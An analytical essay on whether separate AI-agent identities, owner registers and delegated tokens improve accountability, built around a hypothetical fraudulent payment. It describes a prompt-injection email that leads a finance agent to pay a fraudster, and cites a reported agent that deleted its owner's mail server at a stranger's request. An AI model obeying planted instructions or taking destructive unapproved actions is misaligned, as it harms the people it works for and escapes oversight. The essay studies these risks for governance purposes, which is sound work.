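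At the IETF's July meeting in Vienna, participants considered forming a working group on how agents communicate. In votes that the draft minutes describe as non-binding (IETF, 2026), they favoured forming the group with the proposed charter by 154 to 51, but rejected the charter's initial scope by 124 to 38. Many people apparently wanted a group but expected to rewrite its charter. Only 42 were willing to implement the resulting protocols, while 28 were not and 40 had no opinion. Two other proposals for work on agents made less progress that week, according to the news site Forkast.

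The proposed group would leave identity to the WIMSE and OAuth groups. Naveed Ihsanullah objected that those groups' credentials identify a running program, whereas an audit also needs a "durable owner" who was responsible for it. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the work would cover ownership for the purpose of legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested.

McGuinness's instance draft has no field for an owner either. The finance agent's certificate would expire within an hour, but a dispute over the $48,000 could last for years, and Priya might leave the company before it ended. Her employer would need its own register showing who owned the agent on the day of the payment and who took over from her.

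## Whether a separate identity makes anyone more accountable

With an identity of its own, the finance agent would appear in the log beside the $48,000 payment. That doesn't guarantee that anyone would answer for the loss or prevent the next one. The argument that separate identities make someone more accountable has four premises:

1. If agents have their own identities, services can tell an agent from a person.
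2. The record then leads to someone who has a duty to answer for the agent.
3. Others can make that party answer, or get it to change its conduct.
4. The gain exceeds the cost.

If the first three premises are true, agent identities increase accountability. A company has a reason to adopt them only if the fourth is also true.

### Proposals for AI system IDs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) makes an early version of the argument, suggesting that a unique identifier could link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the organisation that runs it). In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare such an identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

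The ID that Chan and colleagues propose has two parts. The identifier refers to one instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The attributes are any useful information about that instance. They tentatively suggest including a document describing the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started the instance or that it started.

In a hypothetical case from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents to do it. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police can follow the IDs back to the original agent and its user. Without IDs, the police could try to trace the sub-agents' network addresses through internet providers, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs could save time. A scammer could also use agents that have no IDs, unless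 the telephone company refused to serve them.

They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents can have a large effect, such as by making big payments. Dana's finance agent would qualify for such an experiment.

### Whether services can tell agents from people

A service can recognise an agent reliably only if the agent presents its identity. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Some agents may disclose more than their documentation mentions, and some may have changed since the review.

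Dana's employer has more control than a public website does. It can give its agents credentials, configure the accounting system to require them, and block unapproved agents on work computers. The first premise is therefore plausible inside one company and weak on the open web.

Identifying the agent doesn't show whose instructions it followed. If the finance agent had paid the fraudster with its own credential, the log would correctly show "finance-agent", but a reader might conclude that the agent had malfunctioned and never look for the fraudster's email.

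In another of Chan and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a trusted third party checks an agent's history for prompt injections and adds a certificate to its ID. This might help here, but the check can miss an injection, and the third party would have to read everything the agent had read, including Dana's mail. A simpler reply is that the first premise requires the service to know only that an agent acted, not why.

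Someone can also steal or copy an ID. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against users, who may lack the expertise to show what went wrong.

### Whether the record leads to anyone

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as a lasting entity with stable goals. A company that gives every run a unique name, such as "finance-agent-run-8841", still lacks thin identity if nothing links that name to a person.

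Reid and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. The agent may use a service account that several people share or that nobody owns. It may work for several people without the company recording whose task it was doing. Or the company may never have linked the agent's identity to a responsible person. They regard all three as control failures that existing standards can fix, and recommend linking each agent's ID to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour.

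Standards can't ensure that the named owner is the right one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an owner may die while the agent keeps running, or hide behind anonymous shell companies. A fraudster might also pay someone else to register an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls the person who registers it a "straw principal", a real, identifiable person who is not the one responsible.

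Even a genuine owner may not be the person most at fault. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's approval or knowledge. The paper lists four parties who might be at fault: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not configured access controls, and the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to the computer's commands.

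The second premise can still hold despite this objection, because an owner's job is to explain what happened and fix what they can, even if they aren't to blame. If Priya owned the finance agent, she would have to explain why it could pay a new account without asking anyone, no matter who bore the $48,000 loss. But the premise depends on the company keeping its list of owners up to date.

### Whether anyone can make that party answer

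A named agent gives its owner something to blame. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that firms could point to an agent's apparently autonomous reasoning to avoid liability. The paper would place responsibility on the people who configure the agent and hold firms strictly liable, meaning that a claimant would not have to prove carelessness. California already bars defendants from arguing in court that the AI autonomously caused the harm, but managers can still blame the agent outside court.

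Some people would accept that explanation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in fictional cases about accidents involving generative AI, including one in which data was lost. 36% of the participants assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the AI's user and the company that had deployed it.

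Much of the AI's share of the blame did not go to the company. Where a participant had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. That range is too wide to support a precise estimate, and real jurors might decide differently because they hear evidence and discuss it. But the experiment suggests that banning the excuse that the AI was at fault does not ensure that whoever had the most control is blamed.

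*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a similar problem with older forms of automation. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over. This protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news coverage mostly blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and a different tank stayed full, which misled the operators. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that looking only at them hides the influence of the designers, managers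 and regulators.

A log that shows only "Dana" puts her in the same position, because nobody else appears in it. Adding the finance agent's name should help, though perhaps less than expected. In four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), a total of 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, where it was unclear which member had caused it. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, apparently because they saw the AI as less autonomous.

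Someone who reads "finance agent, for Dana" in a record might therefore still hold Dana responsible. The experiments did not compare records that named the AI with records that omitted it, so they don't rule out that the extra name would help her.

Naming an owner could also just move the moral crumple zone from Dana to Priya. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that the people who answer for an organisation's results need both discretion over what happens and a reason to fear punishment, whereas people in a moral crumple zone have only the fear. A useful test is therefore whether Priya has that discretion.

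On that test, Priya is a suitable owner if she can narrow the agent's permissions, require approvals and switch it off. If the IT department sets the permissions and the finance director has rejected an approval step because it would slow payments, she is a scapegoat, and the company should name the IT manager or the director instead. No one at the company can retrain the model, so the model's supplier has to answer for how easily the model mistakes an email for an instruction.

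Arbel and colleagues expect human owners to have less control as agents work for longer with less supervision. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", a new kind of legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits. If it had to pay damages, the AIs running it would have fewer resources to pursue their goals, which should give them a reason to be careful.

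This would require new legislation, and it would work only on agents that respond to incentives. The finance agent treated a stranger's text as part of its job, without weighing the risk of fraud. The threat of a fine would not have helped it recognise the email as fraudulent, though it might have led a more careful AI manager to add a check. Dana's employer would also recover little if the algorithmic corporation had little money.

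The third premise therefore holds only when the party named in the record had control over what went wrong and has something to lose. A separate identity can help others find such a party, but it can't give an owner control they lack.

### Managing thousands of identities

The fourth premise is about cost, and one obvious cost is administration. Nobody can assign and review an owner for every short-lived sub-agent.

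Priya can own the finance agent's software and configuration, and each run can inherit her as its owner, so nobody has to assign an owner to every run. In the Chinese identity system that He et al. describe, sub-agents that share a parent agent's connection to its tools also inherit its link to a verified person. The company still has to keep the list of owners current and store the records that connect each run to its parent. That is a real expense, but apart from storage, which grows with the number of tasks, it grows only with the number of agents the company sets up.

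### What traceable agents reveal about their users

The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The websites a person visits already reveal a lot about them, but their instructions to an agent can also reveal what they are trying to achieve and why.

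A permanent identifier could let different services combine such details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments might force deployers to reveal who their users are, and that advertisers or political groups might try to influence particular people's agents. It adds that identifiers could help attackers target particular agents and their users.

One solution is to show each service a different identifier for the same person, as *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) proposes for identity systems in general. A shop and a clinic then could not match their records by comparing identifiers. South suggests cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a single fact, such as its permission to read medical data, without revealing who it is, but considers fitting these methods into existing standards and regulations a significant challenge.

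But an investigator following a fraud across several services needs to make the connections these methods prevent. Somebody therefore has to be able to link the identifiers, and whoever can link them can also track people.

He and colleagues describe how China planned to divide that power in a national system due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows who each person is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center, another government agency, links each agent to a pseudonym but doesn't know the person behind it. Shops and other services learn neither. To identify an agent's user, a legal authority has to compel both agencies to hand over what they know.

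This protects users from businesses much better than from the state. He and colleagues, some of whom work for bodies that run the system, acknowledge that cryptography cannot stop a government that can compel both agencies. A service can also link all the identified requests it receives from one agent over time. If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, services that pool their records could still build a profile.

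Privacy matters less for the finance agent because it does company work on company systems, and Dana's employer could already read the accounting log. The privacy objection is stronger when a person uses an agent at home, especially if every website requires the agent to identify that person.

### When websites turn away agents that identify themselves

A service that can recognise agents can also refuse them. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026) requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, changing only the name their software used to identify itself. When it used the name of ChatGPT's page-fetching agent, 21% of the sites refused a page that they served to a Chrome browser, and another 5% served a different page. Refusal rates across eight AI names ranged from 18% to 28%, compared with 0.5% when the software used Firefox's name.

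When a client that was not a full browser called itself Chrome instead of using an AI name, more than 60% of the refusals it had received disappeared. An agent that identifies itself as AI therefore gets less access than one that pretends to be a browser. This gives developers a reason to hide their agents, which also weakens the first premise.

But anyone can type an agent's name into a request, so many of these refusals may have been aimed at impostors. Chen and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's real fetcher, whose requests come from a published network address. It retrieved 77% of 180 pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. The fetcher declined to open another 14%, and sites blocked only 2%. A verifiable identity seems to prevent many of the refusals that agents face when they identify themselves honestly, at least for this company's fetcher on public pages.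 Small developers without published addresses would need another way to prove their identity, such as signed requests.

Proof of identity will not help an agent when a site's owner wants no agents. Amazon knew whose agent Comet was and still tried to exclude it, and better identification would make such exclusion easier. EFF told the appeals court in that case that companies have tried to limit AI tools that may not serve their business interests, and that giving website owners this power would harm competition.

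*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that an agent should have the same presumption of access as the person it represents, "no more, no less". The agent would have to declare whom it represents, on what scale and for what purpose. Scale matters because a shop that welcomes one customer may reasonably object to an agent that checks its prices ten thousand times a day. Without a rule like this, users lose access when their agents identify themselves, while much of the benefit of identification goes to the websites.

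The fourth premise is therefore strongest for consequential actions inside an organisation, such as Dana's payment, where the employer bears the costs and gets the benefits. It is much weaker for an agent that reads public web pages for a private user, where little can go wrong and identification can reduce the user's privacy and access.

### The case for keeping the person's name on every action

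Some employers may prefer a simple rule that people are responsible for whatever happens under their login. Many already apply this rule to passwords. It is easy to introduce, and nobody can escape it by blaming the software. The person usually knows what the task was meant to achieve, so they are well placed to notice a mistake. If they know every action will carry their name, they have a reason to choose a reliable agent, give it few permissions and check its work. A second name in the log might weaken that reason. Dana might assume Priya had configured the agent safely, while Priya assumed Dana was watching it.

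Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking it, gives this view some support. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with an unreliable automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers made accountable.

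Other results are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in automated cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Whether the pilots felt accountable did matter, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help, but giving them more detailed information about the candidates did.

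In all these studies, people saw a computer's advice and then made a decision, but Dana never saw the payment before it went out. Whether her name on the log could have made her more careful depends on what she was able to do, which differs between the next two cases.

Suppose Dana's employer had ordered her to connect the assistant, chosen its permissions, and raised her workload to 200 invoices a day because the agent would save time. Spending three minutes checking each invoice would take her ten hours. She could not have stopped the fraudulent payment either, since neither agent asked for her approval. Having her name on the log would give her a reason to supervise the agent but no practical way to do it. She might check a few invoices and hope the rest were correct. In the interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people under time pressure put finishing the task ahead of understanding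 how the AI had produced its output.

The rule also takes pressure off the managers who could have prevented the loss. If every failure looks like Dana's, they have little reason to change the permissions and workload they chose. The employer has created a moral crumple zone through its choice of login.

Tom, a hypothetical freelance developer, chose a coding agent and runs it on his own cloud account. He decides which credentials it can reach, and he can make it ask before deleting anything. If it deletes a client's database, it seems fair that he should answer to the client. Knowing that he would have to gives him a reason to restrict the agent beforehand, which he can do. One person quoted in *Looks Fine to Me* would not use an AI's output directly when the task was important, so high stakes can make people more careful.

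Even Tom may supervise badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Tom would be safer relying on narrow permissions than on his own attention.

The simple rule works reasonably well for Tom and badly for Dana because he controls his agent and she doesn't control hers. A shared login forces an employer to treat them alike, since both logs contain only a person's name. A log that names both the person and the agent lets the employer keep the rule for Tom and hold someone else accountable in Dana's case. The company should also write down who sets the permissions and who checks the results, so that Dana and Priya don't each rely on the other.

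### What each arrangement can answer

The table compares three arrangements. In the first, Dana and the agent share her login. In the second, the agent has a delegated token that names them both, and the service logs both names. In the third, the agent has its own identity and a registered owner, but its log entries do not name the user.

| Question | Shared login | Delegated token | Agent identity with an owner |
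|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person or an agent make the request? | No answer | Agent | Agent |
| Whose authority did the agent use? | Dana's | Dana's | Its own; the user is unknown |
| Which run of the agent was it? | No answer | Only if the token identifies the run | Only if the identifier is specific to the run |
| Who must explain the agent's permissions? | No answer | No answer | The owner, if the register is current |
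| Can the company block the agent without locking Dana out? | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| Did Dana ask for this payment? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Did planted text cause it? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The delegated token and the owned identity provide different information, so a company benefits most from using both. The log would then show Dana and the agent, and the register would lead to Priya. Under any arrangement, the company would still need Dana's prompt and the email to answer the last two questions.

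The delegated token alone provides much of the improvement over a shared login. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that existing OAuth tokens and API keys could already help to trace incidents. A company that has delegated tokens should therefore ask what a register of owners would add. For Dana's employer, it would make someone responsible for explaining the agent's permissions.

### The missing evidence

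No published study seems to have compared the speed or accuracy of investigations with and without separate agent identities. The experiments on blame used invented accidents, and those on supervision used older kinds of automation. In its November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report* judged it too early to say whether agent identity systems would be effective or practical at scale.

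Service accounts have long given programs their own identities, so companies' experience with them could be a useful comparison. If accounts with a named owner had shorter or less frequent incidents than accounts without one, that would support the second and third premises. The comparison would have to allow for the possibility that companies that name owners are also better run in other ways.

A direct test of whether separate identities help investigators would not be difficult. Researchers could stage Dana's fraud on a test system and give different groups of investigators the logs that each arrangement produces. They could measure how long each group took to find the email, how many investigators wrongly accused Dana, and how many identified the person who had set the agent's permissions. To learn whether separate identities make owners more careful, researchers would have to follow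 real companies for months and count the permissions the companies narrowed and the losses they had.
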